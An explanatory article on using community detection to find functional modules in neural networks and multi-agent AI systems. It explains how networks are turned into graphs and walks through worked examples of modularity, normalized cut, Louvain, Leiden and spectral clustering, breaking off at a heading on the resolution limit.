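# Finding functional modules in neural networks and multi-agent AI systems with community detection

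## What are functional modules and network communities?

Community detection methods divide a network into groups whose members are more strongly connected to each other than to the rest of the network. The problem comes from the study of social groups, and neuroscientists now widely apply the methods to maps of the brain. More recently, researchers have applied them to artificial neural networks and to systems in which many AI agents work together. They hope the groups will turn out to be functional modules, meaning parts that each do an identifiable job, such as adding numbers or choosing between "is" and "are".

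### Graphs and communities

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. For example, six colleagues, Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev, Eve and Finn, can be the nodes, with an edge between any two who wrote to each other last week. Each edge has a weight, a number for the strength of the tie, which here is the number of messages exchanged. In this example, each pair among Ana, Ben and Cleo exchanged three messages, as did each pair among Dev, Eve and Finn. Cleo and Dev exchanged one. A node's degree is the sum of the weights of its edges, so Ana has degree 6 and Cleo has degree 7.

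Most people would cut this graph between Cleo and Dev. The cut gives a partition, which is a division of all the nodes into groups. The two trios are its communities, and 18 of the 19 messages stay inside them. Anyone can divide six nodes by eye, but with hundreds of thousands, an algorithm has to search through possible divisions and needs a score to compare them. Modularity, the best-known score, compares the edge weight inside groups with the weight expected if the edges were placed at random, while normalized cut penalizes weight between groups. These scores can disagree about which division is best. *Community detection in networks* (Fortunato and Hric, 2016), a user guide to the methods, calls the problem "ill-defined" because the field has no agreed definition of a community or way to validate an algorithm.

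A community is defined only by ties, not by function, so the message counts don't show why the trios exist. The trios could be two project teams, two sets of friends within one team, or the morning and evening shifts. Finding out would require looking at what the six people do.

### Neurons, features and agents

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, the neurons, arranged in layers. A neuron receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The result is its activation, the neuron's output on that particular input. Training sets the weights through a long series of small adjustments. Afterwards they normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. (A weight inside a network is thus a learned multiplier, and an edge weight in a graph is a measure of a tie. The two coincide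 only if someone builds the graph out of the network's own weights.)

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 in all. This count excludes the attention components, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

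Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Arora, Wu and colleagues note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the concepts a network uses do not necessarily correspond to single neurons. Researchers therefore also work with features, which are directions in a network's activations, or particular mixtures of neurons, that represent some property of the input. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists a dictionary of 131,072 features for one layer of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. One is labeled "causality", and a second label for the same feature mentions passages about paired events, "Event A" and "Event B". Language models wrote both labels, which are best read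 as guesses. Arora and colleagues also report that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, which roughly means that explaining a computation takes no more neurons than features. Either neurons or features can serve as the nodes of a graph.

Attribution and ablation are the means of linking such parts to what a model does. Attribution is an estimate of how much a neuron or feature influenced one output. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, take the token that the model rates most probable and give each neuron the score

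a = | h × ∂ log p / ∂h |

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of that token. The derivative is the rate at which the log-probability changes when the activation moves slightly. Multiplied by h, it gives a straight-line estimate of how much would change if the activation fell all the way to zero.

Ablation measures the effect by experiment instead of estimating it. The researcher sets the activations to zero and runs the model again. After the words "Diagnostic services play an", Llama-3.1-8B gives "essential" a probability of 0.75. In six layers with 86,016 neurons in total, Shilov and colleagues found six neurons, one per layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". With those six set to zero, the model's first choice became "crucial", which is wrong after "an".

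An AI agent is usually a language model inside a program that lets it act over many steps, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or work on shared material. For example, one agent might plan a piece of software, three might write it and a fifth might review it. In an interaction graph, the nodes are agents and the edges represent messages, replies, agreement or shared work, so the example of the six colleagues applies almost unchanged. Experimenters can also do the equivalent of ablation by removing an agent and seeing which part of the work fails.

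### Connected, active together, or doing one job

Béna and Goodman (2021) write of modularity in neural networks that "everyone agrees that it's important, but nobody can say exactly what it means" (*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*). Much of the confusion comes from using one word for three properties. People call a group of parts a module when the parts are tightly connected, when they are active together, or when they do one job. A group can have any of these properties without the others.

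Neuroscientists distinguish three kinds of connectivity. Anatomical, or structural, connectivity is the physical wiring of nerve fibres and synapses. The review *Connectivity Analysis in EEG Data* describes functional connectivity as a statistical relation between the activity of different places, which researchers typically measure as a correlation. "Functional" here does not mean that the places do a job together, since two regions may have correlated activity because a third one drives both. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* states that functional connectivity does not specify what caused the dependence. Effective connectivity is the influence that one neural system exerts over another.

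Anatomical and functional graphs of the same brain give different communities. *Community detection in network neuroscience* (Betzel, 2020) describes the match between anatomical and functional modules as inexact and not one-to-one. Anatomical modules tend to be compact regions, as expected if long fibres take a lot of material and energy to build and run. Functional modules often consist of several pieces spread across the brain.

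Shalizi, Camperi and Klinkner (2006), in *Discovering Functional Communities in Dynamical Networks*, argue that a single wiring can support many different sets of functional communities, depending on the dynamics. They use "functional community" to mean a group of nodes with coordinated behaviour. Their extreme case is the globally coupled map lattice, a mathematical model in which every node holds a number and updates it step by step under the influence of all the other nodes. Every node is connected to every other, so the anatomical graph is a single community. Yet in some regimes the nodes form many groups on their own, each internally coherent but only loosely coordinated with the others. Shalizi and colleagues also point to central pattern generators, the nerve circuits behind rhythmic movements, which can reorganize considerably from one rhythm to another while their anatomy stays the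 same.

To find such groups, they measure how much information each pair of nodes shares that bears on the pair's future behaviour. They scale this measure to between 0 and 1 and use it as the edge weight for community detection. They tested this on a simulated piece of hippocampus with 1,000 excitatory and 300 inhibitory neurons, which produces ten seconds of a fast rhythm (gamma) and then ten seconds of a slower one (beta). During gamma, one large community held all 300 inhibitory cells and 199 excitatory ones, and a second held 430 excitatory cells. During beta, the two communities grew to 733 and 518 members, partly by taking in cells that had been silent, and exchanged many cells with each other. When the rhythm changes, the simulation also switches on connections among the excitatory cells, so some of the regrouping may come from changed wiring, which makes this a less clear demonstration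 than the lattice.

The same argument applies to a trained language model, whose weights are the same whether it is completing a recipe or a proof. A graph made from the weights is therefore fixed, but a graph made from activations depends on which texts the researcher ran through the model, and other texts might give other communities. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* uses activations, linking 16,384 features in each layer of two small Gemma 3 models according to how they are active together over a million tokens of educational web text.

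A functional module is a group of parts that does an identifiable job, as shown by a test of behaviour such as ablation. Wiring and joint activity are not enough to establish that a group does a job. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, borrow a comparison from the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, that watching a car's speedometer reveals little about the mechanism that moves the car. The needle follows the speed perfectly, but the car would go just as fast without it. For evidence about what a part of the brain does, neuroscientists rely most on lesions. They look at what a patient or animal can no longer do after injury or surgery has damaged that part.

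Such a module can be a set of directions in the activations rather than a set of whole neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and tried to disable one task while sparing another. In one type of network, they could do this by removing directions in the activations but not by removing neurons, because most neurons served both tasks. A graph whose nodes are neurons would not divide cleanly by task in that type of network, even though the two tasks are separable.

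### Why look for modules

Interest in modules predates usefully large neural networks. Herbert Simon, the economist and computer scientist, described the idea of near-decomposability. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) summarizes it as the claim that a complex system of interconnected modules can adapt quickly because one module can change without upsetting the others. This is a theoretical reason to expect modules in systems that evolved, but whether training produces them in artificial networks has to be tested empirically.

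Dividing a large model into modules is useful mostly for practical reasons. Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion weights and 459,000 neurons, which form about 105 billion pairs. Nobody can read a description at that scale. If the neurons fell into 300 modules, there would be fewer than 45,000 pairs of modules to consider. A researcher could switch off each module in turn and record what broke, which would take 300 experiments. An operator could track 300 activity levels while the model ran and notice when an unusual one rose. Similarly, a company with thousands of agents at work might prefer to monitor a few dozen working groups instead of every message. These uses depend on each module having a function, because an operator would learn nothing from seeing activity rise in an arbitrary group of neurons.

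### Groups that do nothing

Many partitioning methods return groups for almost any graph. Peixoto (2021), in *Descriptive vs. inferential community detection in networks*, illustrates this with a network of 13 hubs with 20 edge-ends each and 230 nodes with a single edge-end, where he joined the ends at random. Almost any method that looks for dense groups without accounting for how the network arose finds 13 communities in it. This happens because a node with one edge is grouped with its only neighbour, so each hub collects its own cluster, and only 13 edges run between clusters. The groups don't reflect any preference among the nodes for particular neighbours, and joining the ends at random again produces new groups unrelated to the first. Peixoto compares them to the "face" that people saw in a photograph of a mountain on Mars.

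*Community detection algorithms* (2009) reports tests on random graphs of 1,000 nodes, where the right answer is that there are no communities. Some methods always found a few clusters. Infomap, which follows the path of an imaginary random walker, correctly put all the nodes into a single group except when edges were scarce. Betzel points out that modularity maximization, a popular method, forces every node into a community, whether or not it belongs in one. He also observes that "wherever neuroscientists search for communities, communities tend to appear", and offers this as evidence that nervous systems are modular. They may well be, but the observation would also hold if the methods detected communities too readily.

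Communities that did not arise by chance may still not do separate jobs. Béna and Goodman designed networks with two communities by densely wiring each half and varying the number of connections between the halves. They gave each half its own image of a handwritten digit. Even at modularity values above 0.4, where 0.5 is the maximum for two equal groups, the halves specialized only weakly in their own digits. Specialization rose sharply only when almost no connections were left between them. These are toy networks, and large models may behave differently, but they show that dense wiring within groups does not always mean the groups do separate jobs.

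A community is best treated as a hypothesis. Betzel, Seguin and Puxeddu recommend this in *Rethinking scale in network neuroscience* (2025) for wiring diagrams that record every neuron and synapse, such as the fruit fly's. They show one community whose neurons all have the same expert label, "tangential cell", and another whose neurons have several labels, all loosely related to taste. The mixed community might be a circuit that the experts had not named, or it might not be a functional unit. Experimenters can test this by silencing its neurons and watching what the animal does.

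## How is a neural network turned into a graph?

To turn a neural network into a graph, a researcher has to choose what the nodes represent and what counts as an edge between them. Both choices limit where module boundaries can fall. A partitioning method cannot split a node, even if the neuron it represents has two functions. If edges connect only neurons in adjacent layers, two neurons five layers apart can join the same community only through the neurons between them, whereas a graph of correlations can link them directly.

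### Weights and correlations

The simplest graph uses the trained weights. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, give two neurons in adjacent layers the edge weight

A_ij = | w_ij |

where w_ij is the learned multiplier on the connection between them. The input pixels and the output classes are nodes too. Biases, the constants that neurons add to their sums, do not enter the graph. Building it takes no data at all, only the assumption that a large multiplier means a strong influence. The assumption fails when the sending neuron is nearly always silent, since a weight of 5 on an activation of zero contributes nothing.

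Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, build the weight graph and also a second graph of the same neurons, with edges

A_ij = ρ_ij²

where ρ_ij is the Spearman correlation between the activations of the two neurons over a set of images. Spearman's measure compares ranks, so it equals 1 whenever one activation always rises with the other, even along a curve. They take each neuron's value before the ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. They expect that how far a sum falls below zero carries some information about whether the neuron's feature is present. The assumption here is that neurons with related activity have related roles, though a shared input can produce the same correlation.

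Correlation graphs are much denser than graphs built from weights. The basic networks that Filan and colleagues trained on handwritten digits have 784 input pixels, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and 10 outputs. Their weights give at most 399,872 edges, and far fewer after pruning, which deletes most of the weights during training. The same 1,818 nodes form about 1.65 million pairs, and nearly any pair can have some correlation.

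An invented example with four neurons shows how much the two graphs can differ. Neurons A and B are in one layer, and both have activation 1 on mathematical text and 0 on other text. Neurons C and D are in the next layer, each with a bias of 1. C receives a weight of −2 from A and −0.2 from B, while D receives −0.2 from A and −2 from B. On mathematical text, C's sum is 1 − 2 − 0.2 = −1.2, which the ReLU turns into 0. On other text, C's activation is 1, and D has the same activations as C on both kinds of text.

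| Edge | A–B | C–D | A–C | B–D | A–D | B–C | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute weight | none | none | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | {A, C} and {B, D} |
| Correlation | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | {A, B} and {C, D} |
| Squared correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | all four together |

Setting A to zero on mathematical text raises C's sum to 0.8, so C becomes active, while D stays at 0. The grouping based on weights therefore shows which neuron controls which, and the grouping based on plain correlations shows which neurons are active on the same texts.

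### Parts that appear together

Most features from a sparse autoencoder are inactive at any moment, so researchers usually count how often two features are active together. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) did this for about 16,000 features in one layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. They counted a feature as active if its coefficient exceeded 1, and two features as co-occurring if both were active within the same block of 256 tokens. They used 50,000 documents, with at most four blocks from each. Because the blocks are so long, an edge in this graph is better evidence of shared subject matter than of successive steps in one computation.

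For features i and j, let m11 be the number of blocks in which both fire, m10 and m01 the numbers in which only i or only j fires, and m00 the number in which neither does. If i fires in n_i of the N blocks and j in n_j, the phi coefficient is

φ = (m11 × m00 − m10 × m01) / √( n_i (N − n_i) × n_j (N − n_j) )

This is the ordinary correlation for two yes-or-no variables. It is 1 if the features always fire together, about 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends not to fire when the other does.

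Li and colleagues also tried four other measures, which handle rare and common features differently. The simple matching coefficient is the share of blocks in which both features fire or both are silent. If two features each fire in 1% of blocks but never in the same one, this coefficient is 0.98, while φ is about −0.01. The overlap coefficient divides the number of blocks in which both features fire by the number in which the rarer one fires, so a feature that fires in 90% of blocks has an overlap of about 0.9 with any unrelated rare feature. Jaccard similarity and the Dice score compare the same joint count with the two features' total activity, but they do not correct for chance either. Two unrelated features that each fire in half the blocks have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 and a φ of 0. In the experiment, the choice of measure changed the groups, although a group for code and mathematics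 appeared under every co-occurrence measure.

A neuron can be active without affecting the prediction, so Shilov and colleagues count how often neurons influence a prediction together, not how often they are active together. For each prompt, they rank neurons by their attribution score at the last token and select the top five in each of the first 30 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, or 150 neurons in total. They leave out the last two layers because influence there spreads over too many neurons. The edge between two neurons depends on how many prompts have both among the selected neurons. This assumes that neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions belong to one mechanism.

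Raw counts would favour popular neurons, which appear with everything. Shilov and colleagues therefore use a z-score as the edge weight, a measure of how unusually high the joint count is given how often each neuron appears. A simple version is

z = (n_ij − e_ij) / √e_ij, with e_ij = n_i × n_j / N

where n_ij is the number of joint appearances and e_ij the number expected if the neurons were unrelated. Take two neurons that each appear in 1% of 10 million prompts, or 100,000 times. By chance they should appear together about 1,000 times, give or take √1,000, which is about 31.6. If the actual count is 1,400, the excess of 400 gives a z-score of about 12.6. Shilov and colleagues keep edges with at least five joint appearances and a z-score of at least 8, so a pair with these values would stay.

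A high z-score is strong evidence that two neurons are related, but the relation may still be weak. The φ of this pair is only 0.004. Over a billion prompts at the same rates, its z-score would be about 126, but its φ would be the same. Pairs of rare neurons can also have higher z-scores than pairs of common ones. Two neurons that each appear in 1,000 prompts should appear together 0.1 times by chance, so appearing together five times gives a z-score of 15.5, higher than that of the common pair, which appears together 1,400 times.

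The chance level also doesn't account for what the prompts are about, so an edge may only reflect that two neurons appear in prompts on the same subject. For example, a quarter of the main collection came from FineMath, a set of mathematical web pages. Suppose two neurons each appear in 1% of all prompts, but only in mathematical ones, and are otherwise unrelated. Each then appears in 4% of the 2.5 million FineMath prompts, and they appear together in about 4,000. The expected number is 1,000, so the z-score is about 95.

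Shilov and colleagues found 17 neurons that make the list of influential neurons for more than 20% of prompts, and they label these "always on". Correcting for popularity does not fully deal with them. A neuron that appears in 20% of prompts and one from the 1% group would be expected to appear together 20,000 times by chance, and by the simple formula an excess of only 6% brings the z-score to 8. Small differences between kinds of text could thus connect an always-on neuron to a large part of the graph. Shilov and colleagues remove the 17 neurons from the communities only after partitioning, so their edges can still affect how the other neurons are grouped.

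### Influence between features and shared tasks

Co-occurrence does not show whether one part acts on another. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, use gradients to measure how much feature j in one layer contributes to feature i in the next. For an input x, the contribution is

a_ij(x) = f_j(x) × ∫₀¹ ( ∂F_i / ∂f_j, evaluated at α f(x) ) dα

where f(x) is the list of feature values in the first layer and F_i is the function that computes feature i from them. The integral is the average gradient as all the values grow together from zero (α = 0) to their actual size (α = 1). The edge weight is the root mean square over the dataset:

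E_ij = √( mean of a_ij(x)² )

A common cause alone does not create an edge between two features, and a feature that is always zero has no influence on the next layer. But the method assumes that influence can be measured fairly along a path from zero, even though the network may never be in the states on that path.

Before partitioning, they replace E_ij with log(E_ij / ε), where ε is the smallest edge needed to keep the model accurate. An edge of 1,000ε then counts only three times as much as an edge of 10ε. Ideally, they would look for modules connected by only a few nodes. That takes a lot of computation, so they use the logarithm as an approximation, which gives more importance to the number of connections than to their size.

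Bushnaq and colleagues also change the nodes, using directions in each layer's activations. They drop directions that barely vary or have no effect on the next layer, and rotate the rest so that each should interact with as few directions in the next layer as possible. A module boundary can then separate two features that are mixtures of the same neurons. The choice of directions is itself a hypothesis, and they report that it helped on small models but did not substantially improve results on language models.

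An edge can also come from tasks. Suppose a researcher has measured which parts of a model matter for which tasks, and writes B_ti = 1 if part i matters for task t and 0 otherwise. This is a two-sided graph, with tasks on one side and parts on the other. Its projection onto the parts has edges

W_ij = Σ_t B_ti × B_tj

so the weight is the number of tasks for which both parts matter. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) describes a network of this kind that links cognitive skills, datasets and parts of a language model, with one projection onto the skills and another onto the parts. (A "module" there is a single part, a node in the graph, and not a group found by partitioning.)

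Projection assumes that parts which matter for the same tasks belong together, so a different list of tasks can give different groups. Broad tasks have an outsized effect, because a task that depends on 10 parts adds 45 pairs to the graph, while one that depends on 100 adds 4,950. Dividing each task's contribution by one less than its number of parts keeps broad tasks from dominating. Co-occurrence graphs are also projections, with prompts or blocks of text in place of tasks. Shilov and colleagues keep exactly five neurons per layer, so every prompt adds the same number of pairs, 11,175.

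### Signs, direction and scale

Many partitioning methods need undirected graphs without negative edges, so researchers discard signs. Hod and colleagues note that their graphs do not distinguish positive from negative associations. Discarding the sign of a weight is often reasonable, because a neuron that suppresses another is as much a part of the mechanism as one that excites it. Squaring a correlation is riskier, because it can join neurons that are never active on the same input, as happened to A and C. Opposite signs can also cancel in an average. If a feature contributes +3 on half the inputs and −3 on the other half, its mean contribution is 0, although it matters on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the root mean square, which is 3 in this example, to avoid this cancellation.

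Discarding direction loses the order of the computation, because an undirected edge doesn't show which neuron sends and which receives. A community can also span many layers that represent the input quite differently, so Hod and colleagues split each community by layer before testing it. Some image networks have skip connections, which carry a neuron's output past the next layer to a later one. Hod and colleagues treat each such use of the output as a separate neuron.

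Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, need a different kind of node. They apply the same small filters at every position of an image, and each set of filters produces a map called a channel. Filan and colleagues make each channel a node. The strength of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values in the small grid of weights that connects them. Many of these networks also normalize each channel between layers, dividing it by its typical spread σ and multiplying it by a learned factor γ, so the edge strength must also include the factor γ/σ. Dividing the channels into groups cannot separate the left half of an image from the right half, because each channel covers the whole image. Filan and colleagues therefore put two images in different input channels, instead of side by side, when they wanted a network to process them separately.

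The most awkward problem for weight graphs is that the weights can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Suppose neuron A uses a ReLU, and all the weights into it, along with its bias, are multiplied by 100, while all the weights out of it are divided by 100. A's activation becomes 100 times larger, but every later neuron receives the same input as before, so the network's output is identical. In the graph, however, the edge between A and C falls from 2 to 0.02 while the edge between B and C stays at 0.2, so C is now connected ten times as strongly to B as to A.

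When Filan and colleagues train networks to be easy to divide, training could improve the score by rescaling alone. To prevent this, they rescale every hidden neuron after each step so that its incoming weights and bias have a combined length of √2. Spearman correlations don't need this correction, because multiplying a neuron's activations by 100 leaves their ranks unchanged. The attribution score also stays the same, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor by which the activation grows. The interaction between two features doesn't depend on the sender's scale, but it does depend on the receiver's, because the contribution is measured in the receiver's units. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore fix the scale of each rotated feature according to its importance to the following layer.

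Rescaling is only one of the ways to change weights without changing behaviour. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) describe others in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which arise when activations in a layer depend on each other or when neurons switch on for exactly the same inputs. In the four-neuron example, A and B always have equal activations, so one could swap C's weights, giving it −0.2 from A and −2 from B, and swap D's in the same way, without changing any output on these texts. The groups in the weight graph would then be {A, D} and {B, C}. Bushnaq and colleagues argue for descriptions of a network that stay the same under all such changes, which would make groups like these less dependent on accidents of training.

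### Graphs of inputs

Some work on modularity in neural networks uses graphs in which the nodes are not parts of the network at all. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Dynamics of DNNs Using Graph Modularity*, make each node an image. At a given layer they compare the activations that two images produce, using the cosine similarity

s_jk = (r_j · r_k) / ( |r_j| |r_k| )

where r_j is the list of all activations in that layer for image j. Each image gets edges to the three most similar ones. With 500 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this gives one graph per layer, always with the same 500 nodes.

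Lu and colleagues use the known classes, such as cats or trucks, as the communities in these graphs instead of searching for groups. They calculate the modularity of these classes at each layer to measure how well the network has separated them by that point. Modularity generally rises with depth. A high value means that images of cats produce similar activations, which could happen whether the network has a separate group of neurons for cats or uses all of its neurons to process them.

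## How do graph partitioning methods find communities?

Partitioning methods differ in how they score a division of the graph and how they search for a good one. We can test them on the graph of six colleagues, with every tie now given weight 1. The graph is then two triangles joined by the edge between Cleo and Dev. It has 7 edges, and its degrees add up to 14 because every edge has two ends.

### Modularity

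Modularity, or Q, is the share of edges inside communities minus the share that random placement would put there if every node kept its degree. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it as a sum over communities:

Q = Σ_s [ l_s / L − ( d_s / 2L )² ]

Here l_s is the number of edges inside community s, d_s is the total degree of its nodes, and L is the number of edges in the whole graph. The squared term is the probability that an edge would fall inside s if every edge were cut in half and the ends were rejoined at random. Each end belongs to s with probability d_s / 2L, so both ends of an edge belong to s with probability (d_s / 2L)². In a weighted graph, sums of weights replace the numbers of edges.

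Each triangle has 3 edges inside it and a total degree of 7, so

Q = 2 × [ 3/7 − (7/14)² ] = 6/7 − 1/2 = 5/14 ≈ 0.36

Other divisions score lower. Moving Cleo into Dev's group gives 0.12, and putting each person in a separate group gives −0.17. A single group containing everyone has a modularity of 0 in any graph. The two trios have a modularity of 0.45 with the original message counts, where ties inside the trios are three times as strong as the tie between them.

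Values of Q are hard to compare between graphs. If a graph consists of m equal groups with no edges between them, Q is 1 − 1/m, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.97 for thirty, although the groups are perfectly separated in both cases. Random graphs can also have high Q.

The score uses random placement of edges as its null model, which Betzel points out is a poor fit for some graphs. In a correlation graph, the edge weights constrain each other. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. Shuffling the edges ignores this constraint and produces sets of correlations that no data could have. One alternative for these graphs is to subtract the same expected weight from the weight between every pair of nodes.

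### Normalized cut

Normalized cut, or n-cut, measures how much of each group's edge weight leaves the group:

n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

W(X_i, rest) is the weight of the edges that leave group X_i, and vol(X_i) is the group's total degree. Each triangle has one edge leaving it and a total degree of 7, so the n-cut of the two triangles is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, or about 0.29. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) multiplies the sum by 1/2, which gives 1/7 for the same partition. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which applies the score to graphs of neurons, omits this factor, so values from different papers may differ by a factor of two.

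The unhalved value also describes a random walk, in which a walker moves from node to node and chooses each edge with a probability proportional to its weight. Over a long walk, a walker inside one triangle leaves it on the next step with probability 1/7. Adding this probability for both triangles gives the n-cut.

Minimizing the weight between groups often doesn't work, because the cut with the least weight may separate a single node from the rest. Suppose a seventh person, Gus, has only one tie, of weight 0.5, to Ana. Separating Gus from everyone else cuts a weight of 0.5, while separating the trios cuts a weight of 1. But all of Gus's edge weight leaves his group, so the n-cut of this division is 1.03, compared with 0.27 for dividing the trios and leaving Gus with Ana. In *GANC*, Tabatabaei, Coates and Rabbat (2011) give this penalty on very small groups as the reason for normalizing.

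Researchers cannot use n-cut to choose the number of groups, because merging two groups never raises the n-cut, and a single group containing the whole graph has an n-cut of 0. They have to compare partitions with the same number of groups, or use some other rule to choose the number.

### Louvain

There are 203 ways to divide six nodes into groups and about 52 trillion ways to divide 20. Finding the partition with the highest modularity is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every graph. Researchers instead use procedures that find good partitions quickly but don't guarantee the best one.

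The most popular is the Louvain algorithm, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, introduced. It starts with every node in its own community and considers the nodes one at a time. It takes each node out of its community and tries adding it to the communities of its neighbours. Adding node i to community C changes modularity by

ΔQ = k_iC / L − k_i d_C / 2L²

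where k_iC is the weight of the edges from i to C, k_i is the degree of i, and d_C is the total degree of C. The node goes wherever the gain is largest, or stays where it was if no move improves the score.

Suppose the algorithm takes the six colleagues in alphabetical order. Placing Ana with Ben gains 10/98, while placing her with Cleo gains only 8/98, because Cleo's higher degree makes a tie to her less surprising. So Ana joins Ben, and Cleo then joins them for a gain of 16/98. Adding Dev to this trio would lower the score by 7/98, so he joins Eve instead. But Eve fits best with Finn, so she moves there and leaves Dev alone. In the next round Dev joins Eve and Finn, and after that no single move raises the score.

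The algorithm then merges each community into one node. The new edge weights are the sums of the old ones, and edges inside a community become a loop from the new node to itself. The algorithm runs the same procedure again on this smaller graph. Here the graph has only two nodes, and joining them would lower modularity by 5/14, so the algorithm stops. In a larger graph, it usually repeats the procedure a few times and produces communities of communities.

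Blondel and colleagues' algorithm divided a graph of 118 million web pages into communities in 152 minutes. They also applied it to the calls among 2.6 million customers of a Belgian mobile phone company and compared the resulting communities with the customers' languages. In all but one of the 36 communities with more than 10,000 members, over 85% of members spoke the same language. The algorithm used only the calls, so this is good evidence that the communities correspond to something outside the graph. The result depends on the order in which the algorithm processes the nodes. In preliminary tests, the order had little effect on the modularity, but partitions with nearly equal modularity can still contain different groups.

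### Leiden

Louvain can return a community whose parts have no connection to each other. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, illustrate this with a seven-node community. Node 0 links nodes 1, 2 and 3 to nodes 4, 5 and 6, but has many ties elsewhere. Once its outside neighbours have formed a community, Louvain may move node 0 there, leaving the two trios with no path between them inside their community. Each of the six nodes may still be in the best community available to it, because most of its ties are to its own trio. Moving one node at a time cannot separate the trios, and merging the community into a single node prevents Louvain from separating them later.

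Traag and colleagues looked for such communities in six large networks. They counted a community as badly connected if their own algorithm, run inside it, split it into smaller groups, which gives a lower bound on the true number. After Louvain's first full run, 23% of the communities in a network of Amazon products were badly connected. Running Louvain again from its own result increased modularity but made the connections worse. In DBLP, a publication database, the share of fully disconnected communities rose to 16%. These errors are serious for a researcher who assumes that the nodes in a community share a function, since some of the nodes may have no ties to each other.

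The Leiden algorithm adds a refinement step between moving and merging. Within each community, it starts again from single nodes and merges those that are well connected to the community into subcommunities. It chooses randomly among the merges that improve the score, with larger improvements more likely. Each subcommunity then becomes a node in the smaller graph, but subcommunities of the same community start out grouped together. The next round can separate them if they don't belong together. In the example, the two trios would become two nodes instead of one.

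Traag and colleagues prove that every community Leiden returns is connected. Repeated runs also converge to a partition in which moving any part of a community elsewhere would not improve the score. Leiden had more badly connected communities than Louvain after one run, but fewer from the second run onwards. In a citation network of almost 10 million nodes, it took more than 750 runs on average before a run changed nothing. Leiden is also faster, because after its first pass it revisits only nodes whose neighbours have moved. On the hardest artificial test, with 10 million nodes, Louvain's first run took almost two and a half days and Leiden's took less than 10 minutes. Modularity improved less, for example from 0.826 to 0.839 on DBLP.

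### Spectral clustering

Spectral clustering looks for a partition with a low n-cut by turning the graph into a set of points in space. It uses the graph Laplacian, a matrix obtained by subtracting the table of edge weights A from a table D with the nodes' degrees on its diagonal: L = D − A. (This L is a matrix, not the number of edges.) If every node i has a number f_i, then

fᵀ L f = Σ over edges of w_ij ( f_i − f_j )²

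This sum is small when strongly tied nodes have similar numbers. Minimizing the n-cut for two groups is the same as minimizing this sum when f can take only two values, one for each group, with the values adjusted for the groups' total degrees. That problem is NP-hard. Allowing f to take any values makes it an ordinary problem in linear algebra, whose solutions are the eigenvectors of

L f = λ D f

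The eigenvalue λ is small if f changes little along the edges. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, which occurs when f gives every node the same number. For the two triangles, the next eigenvalue is about 0.20, and its eigenvector assigns 1 to Ana and Ben, 0.59 to Cleo, −0.59 to Dev, and −1 to Eve and Finn. The signs separate the two triangles, and the values for Cleo and Dev are closer to 0 because an edge joins them across the divide.

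To find k groups, the algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and gives each node k coordinates, one from each eigenvector. It then groups the resulting points with k-means, which places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

The user has to choose k. One rule is to look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues. The eigenvalues for the triangles are 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.63, so the largest gap comes after the second and suggests two groups. Von Luxburg warns that this rule works well only when the groups are pronounced and is ambiguous otherwise. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* uses four groups, partly to save computation. It reports similar results for seven and ten groups but different results for two, so the choice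 of k affected the conclusion.

Because f can take any values, the result can also be far from the best cut. Von Luxburg gives the example of a ladder-shaped graph with rungs missing from one half. If it has 400 nodes and 100 rungs, cutting both rails in the middle divides it evenly and removes 2 edges. Spectral clustering without degree adjustment instead separates the two rails, cutting all 100 rungs. She thinks the method is popular mainly because the linear algebra is easy to solve, not because the solutions are especially good. For very large graphs, even the linear algebra can be too slow. Tabatabaei and colleagues avoid eigenvectors by starting from single nodes and repeatedly merging the pair of groups that most improves a score equivalent to n-cut.

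### The resolution limit

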